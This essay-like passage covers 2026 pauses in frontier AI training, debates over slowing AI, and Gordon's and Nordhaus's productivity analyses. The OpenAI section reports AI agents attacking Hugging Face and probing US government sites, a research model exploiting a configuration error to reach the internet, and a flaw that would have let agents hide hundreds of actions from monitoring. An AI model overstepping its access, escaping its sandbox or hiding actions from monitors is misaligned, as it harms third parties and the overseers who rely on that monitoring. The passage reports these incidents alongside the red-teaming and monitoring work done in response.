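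The argument also applies to restraint. Cloning can be read as a ban that worked or as a product that nobody wanted. Both readings may be partly right, and adding more cases won't settle the question unless they include technologies that rivals badly wanted.

Fisher and Severini also think that belief in inevitability helps to bring AGI about. Lanier said something similar, but he left out the step that they supply. A company that thinks AGI might never come loses little by declining to build it, but if it is certain that a rival will build AGI, declining only means that the rival gets there first. If enough companies reasoned this way, they would produce the race that each of them expected. This is plausible, but neither Lanier nor Fisher and Severini measure how strong the effect is.

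### OpenAI stops and starts again

The pauses of 2026 began after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that succeed. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company was also cautious because it had early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

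The halt was partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs to see how models behaved, and used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring continues after training resumes, so it may slow the company for longer than the two-week halt did.

A wider halt came in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the cause was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out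 of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

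A determinist would say that OpenAI was doing maintenance. A car maker that stops its production line to repair a dangerous fault isn't leaving the car business, and it may sell more cars afterwards. The same explanation covers OpenAI's decision to shelve another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, since selling a product that misbehaves is bad for business and the company keeps what it learned from building it. If this explanation is right, OpenAI will go back to work once the fault is repaired or a rival threatens to overtake it. Maintenance would no longer be a good explanation if OpenAI stayed stopped while a competitor took its customers, or kept a model off the market for years while others sold equivalent ones. On whether OpenAI would resume work, the September pause went as the determinist would expect.

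### Attempts to slow everyone

Staff at the AI companies were already saying that a single company could do little on its own. In July 2026, senior employees of several of them signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI development. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reports in *دعوى قضائية* ("Lawsuit") that they acknowledged strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the statement as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown rather than to slow down now. One blogger who missed the chance to sign wrote in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) that market competition and the need to pay off debts were driving the leading companies.

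On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the theme in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* lists the essay's three proposed steps: companies let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments try to bring in authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours.

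Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that in 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to act on their own or deceive people effectively. By 2026 he thought the situation "totally different", and argued that one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research. A determinist could also accept this argument, since a delay can be worth having even if it only postpones the result.

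A determinist would point out, though, that in February Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. A company can easily promise to stop at a distant danger point, but the promise gets harder to keep as that point approaches. A pledge that a company kept even after doing so became difficult would be evidence against this reading.

The US government showed little interest in forcing companies to slow down. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes it as a voluntary promise to "self-police". A determinist would say that the companies signed the accord because it didn't bind them. That explanation would look wrong if a signatory gave up something valuable because of the accord while a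 rival did not.

Companies that agree to pause without a law requiring it can run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to offer customers less. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed such an agreement in *Coordinated pausing*: when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause and the others would pause related work too. Shorouk News describes a suit in a Californian federal court in which the plaintiffs claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI made an illegal agreement to slow down, and that paying subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The suit may fail, and public statements of support for a slowdown are far from a contract. Still, competition law is one of the forces that keep the race going here, and legislators can change it.

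### October and November

The companies went on releasing products. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new models or services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in roughly the first eight days of October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source for the count, says Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies can slow the training of future models while selling existing ones, so these releases don't prove that anyone was insincere, but they do show that customers would have noticed little of a slowdown.

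Anthropic announced the longest of the year's pauses on 30 November in a second essay by Amodei. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted better security and alignment (making a model act as its makers intend), and he did not tie the delay to a particular incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work.

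Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the papers for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The critic accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

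WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks is still about six weeks ahead. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. None of the pauses was therefore long enough for a company with a comfortable lead to lose its place, although even a short one would have set back a company level with its rivals. Because the companies paused at different times, the best model in the world could keep improving throughout.

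The six weeks did not undo the year's acceleration either. After looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the change. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of a year and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make about as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

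The events of 2026 show that a single firm can stop part of its work for some weeks, at its own expense, and then start again. No industry stopped, and it is still unclear whether one could, because nobody has yet tried to make every company stop at once.

### What a binding limit could do

By the end of November the companies themselves were asking for stronger measures. Amodei now wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside audits, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. Ya Libnan also reports that he proposed companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research.

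A rule of this kind could prevent the explosion Good hypothesized. In Yudkowsky's schedule, the time between doublings of speed keeps halving without limit. If every doubling needed a new model, and the law kept that model out of research for its first 90 days, the time between doublings could not fall below about three months. Speed would still rise sixteenfold a year, but the growth would be exponential rather than explosive, and people would have three months to study each model. The rule would be less effective if older models could do the same research during the wait, or if companies made large improvements without training anything that counted as new.

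On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, asking for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. In 2021, as Fisher and Severini record, Altman had called the future that technology would bring "unstoppable". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the new proposal names nobody to verify the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them, a weakness similar to that of the biological weapons treaty.

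A law also faces serious objections. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Even the voluntary steps have proved hard to carry out. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but says the companies have only partly kept it because they also have trade secrets to protect. Amodei himself calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want to lose the benefits of advanced AI or let authoritarian states build it first.

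Governments may have more power to slow AI development than they have used. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down, beginning with a temporary ban on improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Such a requirement would cover only American companies and would need a president who wanted it. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

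A determinist would say that competition between countries produces this inaction, because no government will bind its own companies while another country might overtake it. The best evidence against that view would be an enforceable limit in the United States that stayed in force after the country lost its lead of six to twelve months over China, or an agreement with inspections that both countries kept when one could have gained by cheating. A smaller test will come in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Competition would not explain an extension made while a rival moved ahead.

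## Robert Gordon's measurements of the productivity slowdown

Robert Gordon's figures for the United States, which go back to 1890, show that productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970. They challenge the assumption behind asking whether people can slow technology down, which is that it is speeding up. Gordon, of Northwestern University, presented the figures in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a history that ends with a forecast of slow growth until 2040. The measurements could be right even if the forecast is wrong. When the economist Daniel Sichel reviewed the book mainly for its view of future technology, Gordon replied in *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article* (2016) that it is mainly about the past.

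### How growth accounting works

Gordon's measure of innovation is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth + capital's share × capital growth)

The shares are the fractions of the economy's income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Economists use them as weights because a competitive employer pays about as much for an extra hour of work as that hour adds to output. If workers receive two thirds of all income, 1% more labour should raise output by about two thirds of 1%. The weights are less accurate where firms are powerful enough to underpay workers or overcharge customers.

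Modica (2017) explains in *Productivity and progress*, a review of the book for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that the labour figure in these calculations is usually more than a count of hours, and that Gordon adjusts it for schooling. If better-educated workers get more done in an hour, Gordon counts the difference as extra labour, not as innovation.

In a hypothetical year, output grows 3.5%, hours worked 1% and capital 4%, while rising education makes the average hour of work 0.6% more productive. Labour receives two thirds of income and capital one third. Education-adjusted labour grows 1.6%, contributing about 1.07 percentage points to output growth, and capital contributes another 1.33. Together they account for 2.4 points, leaving 1.1 points for growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

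Gordon does the same calculation starting from output per hour, which grows 2.5% in this example. Capital grows three points faster than hours, and a third of that, one point, is its contribution to growth in output per hour. Economists call this contribution "capital deepening" because each worker has more equipment to use. Education contributes two thirds of 0.6, or 0.4 points. Subtracting both from 2.5% leaves 1.1% for TFP, as before.

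The remainder includes better organisation as well as better technology, and the line between innovation and capital is partly a matter of convention. Gordon calls that line fuzzy in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 360*. If a new computer does twice the work of an old one, statisticians may count it as two computers. The improvement then counts as extra capital in the firms that buy it, and less growth is attributed to TFP. Output per hour reflects both capital and TFP, so it is a useful check on conclusions drawn from TFP alone.

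### The rise and fall in the figures

Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, gives these growth rates for output per hour. The last column shows how long output per hour would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | 47 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 25 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 43 |
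| 1994–2004 only | 2.26 | 31 |
| 1970–1994 and 2004–2015 combined | 1.38 | 51 |

Growth in output per hour revived from 1994 to 2004, as networked computers spread through offices and shops, but it was still slower than between 1920 and 1970. The revival then ended. Growth was only 0.5% a year in the six years to 2015, according to *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

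Kurzweil published his law in 2001, in the middle of the revival. His theory required growth to keep rising, but within a few years it had fallen. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Frey (2026) still counts the computer age as the only burst of productivity growth since the 1970s, and puts growth during it at roughly 3% a year. His figure is probably higher than Gordon's because official productivity statistics usually cover only businesses, while Gordon's cover the whole economy.

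The changes in TFP growth are even larger in proportion. Gordon found that education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount in 1890–1920, 1920–70 and 1970–2014. The faster growth of the middle period therefore came almost entirely from TFP, which grew nearly three times as fast then as in the other two. Since growth in the middle period was 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year higher, this implies that TFP grew roughly 0.6% or 0.7% a year before 1920 and after 1970, and a little under 2% a year in between.

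Since 1970, TFP growth has followed the same pattern as output per hour. It rose for about eight years from 1996, and after 2004 it fell below even its 1970–96 rate, as Modica notes. Gordon's London lecture, *The Current Growth Slowdown from the Perspective of the Special Century* (2016), dates 70% of all TFP growth since 1890 to the fifty years from 1920.

Lanier asked whether Kurzweil chose his milestones to fit the curve he wanted, and someone could ask the same about Gordon's dates. A period that began in 1930 or ended in 1980 would give different averages. The best way to answer is to check whether the slowdown also appears in someone else's figures.

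### Nordhaus's check

The economist William Nordhaus built his own TFP series in a review of Gordon's book for The New York Review of Books. For the years up to 1950 he used estimates for the private economy from an early study by John Kendrick, and for later years he used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private business. The two sources agree closely for the years they share, 1948 to 1970, with TFP growth of 2.13% and 2.03% a year.

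In Nordhaus's series, total factor productivity grew 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1970 and 1.0% a year from 1970 to 2014. Over 44 years, growth of 1.7% a year would raise output from the same labour and capital to about 2.1 times its starting level, compared with about 1.55 times at 1.0%. If the earlier rate had continued, Americans could have produced over a third more in 2014 from the same inputs.

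Nordhaus concluded that Gordon's basic hypothesis "looks rock solid", and added that the economic data showed no trace of a coming singularity. His comparison doesn't depend on Gordon's choice of 1920 as a boundary, because he compared all the years in his series before 1970 with all those after. He also found that TFP growth varied little from decade to decade after 1970, so no single bad decade accounts for the low average.

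Nordhaus's series supports some parts of Gordon's account better than others. In Gordon's series, TFP grew very fast during the Great Depression and the Second World War. Nordhaus's series doesn't show this, and its growth rate rises more smoothly from 1890–1920 to 1920–70. The two series disagree about when growth peaked, which is a reason for caution in explaining what caused the peak. Nordhaus's series also isn't a fully independent check on Gordon's, because both rely on official price statistics and an error in those would affect both.

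### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon's explanation is that some inventions matter far more than others, and that an exceptional group arrived together in the late nineteenth century. The most important were electricity and the internal combustion engine. Running water, the telephone, chemicals and modern medicine also belong to what he calls the second industrial revolution, which followed the steam engines and cotton mills of the first. In 1870 Americans lit their homes with flames, heated them unevenly and travelled by horse. By 1970 they had electric light and central heating, and travelled by car and jet.

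Many of these changes can't happen twice. A family that gets running water stops carrying buckets, and a better tap later saves it very little work. Once nearly everyone can travel by car, improving the car brings smaller gains than replacing the horse did. Modica points out that long-distance passengers travel no faster today than they did on the first modern jets of the 1950s. Gordon also counts the move from farms to cities as a change that can happen only once.

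Gordon dates the third industrial revolution, the digital one, from about 1960. He thinks it mattered less because it affected a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information. Food, clothing, housing, transport and health changed more slowly after 1970 than before. Offices changed completely, as word processors replaced repeated typing and electronic catalogues replaced card files. But Gordon argues that most businesses had finished this change by about 2005, and that the equipment and productivity of office workers then stayed much the same for a decade. In his view, the productivity revival ended because most of the economy had already received a one-time benefit from computers and the internet.

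This explanation fits the pattern, but the figures don't prove it, because growth accounting measures a remainder without identifying its cause. Nordhaus accepts that a decline in fundamental inventions contributed, but he also blames rising energy prices, heavier regulation and the shift from manufacturing to services, where productivity grows more slowly. Another possible cause is that fewer young firms were challenging old ones. The share of workers employed by firms no more than five years old fell from 19.2% in 1982 to 10.7% in 2011. If causes like these produced most of the slowdown, better policy could restore some of the lost growth without any new great invention.

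The explanation also has trouble with the period 1890–1920, when output per hour grew only 1.5% a year even though electric light, the telephone and the motor car had already been invented. Gordon's answer is that great inventions take decades to spread and improve. But the same delay means that slow growth in any one decade is poor evidence that the decade's inventions are minor. His better evidence is that the revival lasted only about ten years, even though computers had been spreading for over thirty years by then.

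Gordon and his critics also disagree about how much human choices shaped productivity growth. Gordon gives government and war much of the credit for rapid growth between 1929 and 1950. He argues that unions and New Deal laws raised wages and shortened hours, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently, and that factories learned better methods under wartime pressure. The number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts doubted this account because private research and publications on new technology declined during the war.

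Gordon sounds more like a determinist, though, about where the inventions came from. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson argued that he had neglected institutions, such as the post office, that helped Americans to innovate. Gordon replied that institutions such as the patent system hardly changed in those years, and that inventors were responding to technological opportunities. So although he doubts that technology is accelerating, he does not share Lanier's view that people decide its course.

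### The headwinds and the forecast

Gordon thinks slower innovation is only one reason to expect living standards to rise slowly. He calls the others "headwinds". The 2012 paper that began the debate listed six, according to Elwes's *Interview with Professor Robert Gordon*. By 2016 Gordon was concentrating on four: education, ageing, inequality and government debt.

Gordon starts his forecast for 2015–40 from past growth in output per hour. He averages the years since 1970, leaving out 1994–2004 because he thinks a decade like that is unlikely to happen again. This gives 1.38% a year, from which he subtracts an amount for each headwind.

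| Measure | Growth 1920–2014 (% a year) | Forecast 2015–40 (% a year) | What Gordon subtracts at this step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.20 | 0.18 for slower gains in education |
| Output per person | 2.11 | 0.80 | 0.40, mainly for the retirement of the baby boomers |
| Median income per person | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 for rising inequality |
| Median income after taxes and benefits | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.10 for higher taxes or lower benefits as debt grows |

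The last row gives the lowest growth rate, 0.3% a year. At that rate, a typical American's disposable income would rise by about 8% in 25 years, compared with 52% at the earlier rate. Most of the difference between 1.20% and 0.30% has nothing to do with technology. Ageing reduces the hours worked per person, and inequality and debt affect who receives the income. A country could have all three problems while its technology improved faster than ever, so only the first row bears on whether technical progress is accelerating.

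Ageing matters partly because an earlier rise in working hours had hidden the productivity slowdown. After 1970, large numbers of American women took paid jobs, which raised hours worked per person. Modica reports that this kept income per person growing even though productivity had slowed. Since about 2000, hours per person have fallen, so nothing has made up for slow productivity growth.

Gordon's forecast for output per hour still implies continued progress. At 1.2% a year, output per hour would be 35% higher in 2040 than in 2015. Gordon expected robots, driverless vehicles and artificial intelligence to supply part of that increase. A useful new AI product therefore refutes his forecast only if it raises growth above 1.2% a year.

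His decision to leave out the revival also matters less than it may seem. If he had averaged all the years from 1970 to 2014 and subtracted the same amount for education, he would have forecast growth of 1.44% a year. Output per hour would then rise 43% by 2040, whereas growth at the 1920–70 rate would double it. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that the years to 2040 will resemble those since 1970. Nordhaus, who was confident about the measurements, called the forecasts "highly speculative".

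### Benefits that the figures miss

Kurzweil had argued in advance that official statistics would understate growth, and many economists have since made a similar point about digital goods. Online maps and search engines cost their users nothing, so GDP largely leaves out their value to those users. If such benefits have grown quickly, the measured slowdown in productivity may not be real.

Gordon agrees that GDP misses a lot, but he thinks it missed even more before 1970. American infant mortality was 22% in 1890 and later fell below 1%, and GDP doesn't count the lives saved. It also leaves out most of the benefit of clean running water and indoor bathrooms. Gordon cites calculations by Crafts in which including the value of longer lives triples the growth of GDP per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50.

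Price statistics were also worse in the past. To measure real output, statisticians have to separate price increases from improvements in quality. The consumer price index left out cars until the mid-1930s, by which time they had already transformed American life. After 1970, statisticians adjusted computer prices for increases in computing power, as they had long done for improvements in cars. If Gordon is right, correcting all these errors would make the slowdown look larger.

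Nordhaus's lighting example shows how large such an error can be. Lighting a room for 50,000 hours with ordinary bulbs takes about 50 bulbs and costs about $350, including the electricity. One LED bulb does the same job for $35. The price of light has fallen 90%, but when the new bulb enters the price index, statisticians assume that a dollar still buys the same amount of lighting. Similar errors occurred when kerosene lamps replaced oil lamps and electric bulbs replaced kerosene lamps. Those earlier errors support Gordon's claim that GDP missed much of the earlier progress, but the LED error is recent, which shows that statisticians still miss large improvements.

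Output per hour roughly doubled between 1970 and 2014, but at the 1920–70 rate it would have grown 3.4-fold. For unmeasured benefits to explain the whole gap, the 2014 figures would have to omit goods and services worth about two thirds of everything they included. That is nearly $12 trillion in a single year, on top of what they would have missed if errors had stayed as large as they were before 1970. Free maps and search engines are valuable, but it is hard to believe that they are worth that much.

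Gordon's answer therefore shows that mismeasurement doesn't explain away the slowdown. It is less useful for estimating the true size of the slowdown, because the result depends on the monetary value assigned to a longer life. Leaving health out, on the grounds that it isn't a measure of technology in general, would make the difference between the two periods smaller.

### Better tools for science

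Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Gordon's university, accepts that progress has been uneven but rejects the pessimism about its future. He argues that science advances when it gets better instruments, which can make harder inventions possible even if the easy ones have already been made. Microscopes helped to establish that germs cause disease, and X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA. Scientists now have powerful computers, lasers and machines that read genes quickly, and Mokyr expects these to lead to inventions that nobody can yet describe.

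An invention that improves research could also avoid the limit that Gordon describes. The benefit of running water stops growing once every home has it, but a tool that helps scientists can keep contributing after every laboratory has one, because each discovery may lead to others. This is a milder version of Good's argument. Technology again helps to produce better technology, but people still do the research and the process need not be explosive.

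Gordon accepts that invention continues. He answers optimists that output per hour grew only 1.38% a year in 1970–94 and 2004–15, although technology advanced throughout both periods. Scientists were already using rapidly improving computers in those years, so better instruments are not enough by themselves to bring back the growth of 1920–70. Mokyr can reply that the newest instruments are different in kind, or that their effects will take decades to appear, as those of electricity did, and past productivity figures can't show whether he is right.

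Better research also has to reach the rest of the economy. Gordon cites a calculation by the economic historian Gregory Clark that over 80% of corporate spending on research and development is in industries that produce less than 5% of the economy's value. If better tools raised productivity growth in those industries from 4% a year to 8%, the direct effect on the whole economy would be at most 0.2 percentage points. The effect would be larger only if other industries used the resulting inventions. Electricity spread that way, but Clark points out that cooks, waiters and cleaners still do much of their work as people did before the industrial revolution.

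A more general objection to the forecast is that the history of old inventions may not be a guide to new ones. An economist who forecast growth by averaging the previous decades would have predicted slow progress in 1870, just before the fastest century of growth in history, and rapid growth in 1970, just before the slowdown. Gordon's method works well as long as nothing important changes, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think something will. He limits the risk by looking only 25 years ahead. But he also relies on a single cluster of great inventions, and one case can't show how often such clusters occur.

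### Gordon on generative AI

Gordon wrote his book before AI systems could hold a conversation or write useful software. In his 2016 lecture he called AI "evolutionary" and listed legal searches, reading medical scans, speech recognition and translation among its uses. He thought companies used big data mostly for marketing, where one firm's gain is another's loss. His account is a poor description of what AI can do in 2026, but his claim was about AI's effect on productivity, and more capable AI doesn't automatically raise productivity.

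After the release of ChatGPT, Gordon applied the same reasoning to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. In the unSILOed Podcast interview, he suggested dividing workers into three groups, one of which produces goods in mines, farms and factories. He expected generative AI to have a fairly minor effect on this group's work, much smaller than that of earlier automation, because these workers don't create text or images.

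In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Gordon said of AI, "It's not going to be a revolution." He expected it to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had. He said smartphones and apps had brought only modest gains, which were minor compared with those from replacing horses with trucks or trains with aeroplanes. He also doubted that AI could automate enough work to make much difference to the whole economy. He said he would be happy to be surprised, because everyone wants more growth.

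Gordon's predictions about office work have become more dramatic. Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A* ("The future of work with AI") reports his prediction that AI will transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years. He compares this with Microsoft Excel, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s before better-paid jobs such as financial analyst appeared. In 2016 he had argued that jobs would not disappear en masse because innovation was moderate. The two statements may be compatible, because an occupation can be transformed without losing its workers.

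The new prediction is harder to reconcile with his forecast for productivity. If white-collar workers account for half of all hours, and AI saves a quarter of the time in a third of their jobs, the economy could produce the same output with about 4% fewer hours. Spread over five years, that would raise annual growth in output per hour by nearly 0.9 percentage points, from the 1.2% he forecast in 2016 to about 2.1%. This is close to the rate during the computer revival but well below that of 1920–70. Philenews also reports that productivity has grown faster since 2020 than he predicted, though AI may not be the reason.

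## William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

In his 2016 review of Gordon's book for The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus wrote that economic data show "no trace of a coming Singularity". Readers sometimes credit Gordon with the statement, an easy mistake because the preceding sentence describes his lack of sympathy for such ideas. Nordhaus was less dismissive than the phrase sounds on its own. He added that, with computers winning at chess and Go, it seemed prudent to keep an eye on superintelligence.

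He had already proposed a way of doing so in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), a working paper that he revised in 2017 and published in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He defines an economic singularity as a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth caused by information technology. He dates it from when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

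An economic singularity and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines might become vastly more intelligent while shortages of labour or materials limited economic growth. In Nordhaus's model, growth can explode even if nobody builds an ultraintelligent machine.

### Why substitution decides the outcome

Computing became cheaper by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Nordhaus's explanation is that an economy can't run on information alone. People love their phones but can't eat them, and every product also takes some labour, energy and materials. His model therefore has two inputs:

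Y = F(A × K, L)

Y is output, K is the amount of information capital (such as computers and software), and A is the productivity of each unit of that capital. L is labour, which here stands for all the ordinary inputs. A × K, the effective amount of information capital, rises when computers get better or when firms buy more of them.

If A × K grows much faster than L, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use one input in place of the other. For example, if information becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the elasticity is 1.5 if firms respond by using 1.5% more information per hour of labour, and 0.5 if they use only 0.5% more.

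Economists often write a production function with a constant elasticity, σ, like this:

Y = [a × I^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

I is effective information capital and a is its weight. Suppose the weight is 30%, and both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.3/I + 0.7/L)

Ten times as much information shrinks the 0.3 to 0.03 and raises output to 1.37. With unlimited information, that term disappears and output reaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Better computers therefore can't raise output by more than about 43% unless the ordinary inputs grow too.

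The same calculation applies to a plumber who spends three hours of a ten-hour day on paperwork and seven on pipes. If software does the paperwork instantly, she can spend all ten hours on pipes and do 43% more plumbing, but better software can't help her any further.

With a higher elasticity, the same increases in information have very different effects:

| Amount of information | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
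|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.43 | 15.8 | 942 |

If the elasticity is above 1, output has no ceiling, because firms can keep replacing the scarce input with the abundant one. At exactly 1, output still has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in information only doubles it. Below 1, there is always a ceiling. With the same 30% weight, unlimited information would raise output about fourfold at an elasticity of 0.8 and about 25-fold at 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless growth from information alone, but would still allow an enormous increase.

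Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate why AI might have a higher elasticity than earlier machines. Flying an aircraft with one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot. A drone needs no pilot on board, so the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. He also doubts that energy must impose a limit, at least on computing. The energy needed for one calculation had, by his estimate, fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, but the energy needed to move a sofa had not fallen in the same way.

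### How growth runs away in the model

The table shows only how much output a given amount of information produces. To get runaway growth, Nordhaus adds that people save part of their output and turn it into more capital. Growth in any year is then:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises 1%. In a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

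If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero as information becomes abundant. Output growth falls to the growth rate of labour, so output per worker stops rising. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth eventually becomes constant too. With α at 30%, A rising 10% a year and a fixed amount of labour, the economy would eventually grow about 4.3% a year.

If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 100% and labour stops holding growth back. Output builds more capital, and each unit of capital produces more than it did the year before. Leaving out wear and tear, growth then approaches:

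growth of Y = h + s × Y/K

Here h is the growth rate of A and s is the share of output that people save. Y/K is output per unit of capital, and it also grows at the rate h. Suppose h is 10%, people save 20%, and Y/K starts at 0.5. Growth starts at 20% a year. It rises to 30% after about seven years, when Y/K has doubled, and to 90% after two more doublings.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed amount of labour and a 10% annual rise in A. Little seemed to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth rose past the top of his chart. Growth passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, and he uses that 80% share as a marker in his tests.

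Workers do well in this simulation even though their share of income falls towards zero, because total income rises so fast that by year 80 wages are growing 200% a year. In the table's milder case, with an elasticity of 2 and 100 times as much information, labour's share falls from 70% to 19%, but output is 13.7 times as large, so workers earn 3.7 times as much.

This result assumes that all workers are alike. If machines could completely replace one group, that group's pay would fall along with the price of the machines. Nordhaus compares such workers with the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were prized for adding columns of figures in their heads until adding machines arrived.

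### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus (2017) applied six tests to American data, and the published version uses the same six. Most of his data series end between 2012 and 2015.

A singularity requires an elasticity of substitution above 1, so Nordhaus first examined estimates of it. For capital and labour as a whole, earlier studies and recent data put the elasticity near 1, but couldn't reliably show whether it was above or below. For information capital it seemed to be above 1, although the newest evidence suggested that the elasticity for equipment might have fallen below 1 since 2000. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous. The ceiling changes so much between elasticities of 0.8 and 1 that an estimate of "about 1" leaves the outcome almost entirely uncertain.

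The most obvious sign of a singularity would be accelerating productivity. Nordhaus tested for this using the two total factor productivity series he had compared in his review of Gordon's book. Neither shows acceleration, and growth was only about 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so the test was clearly negative. He pointed out that even a positive result would have been weak evidence, because productivity can accelerate for many other reasons.

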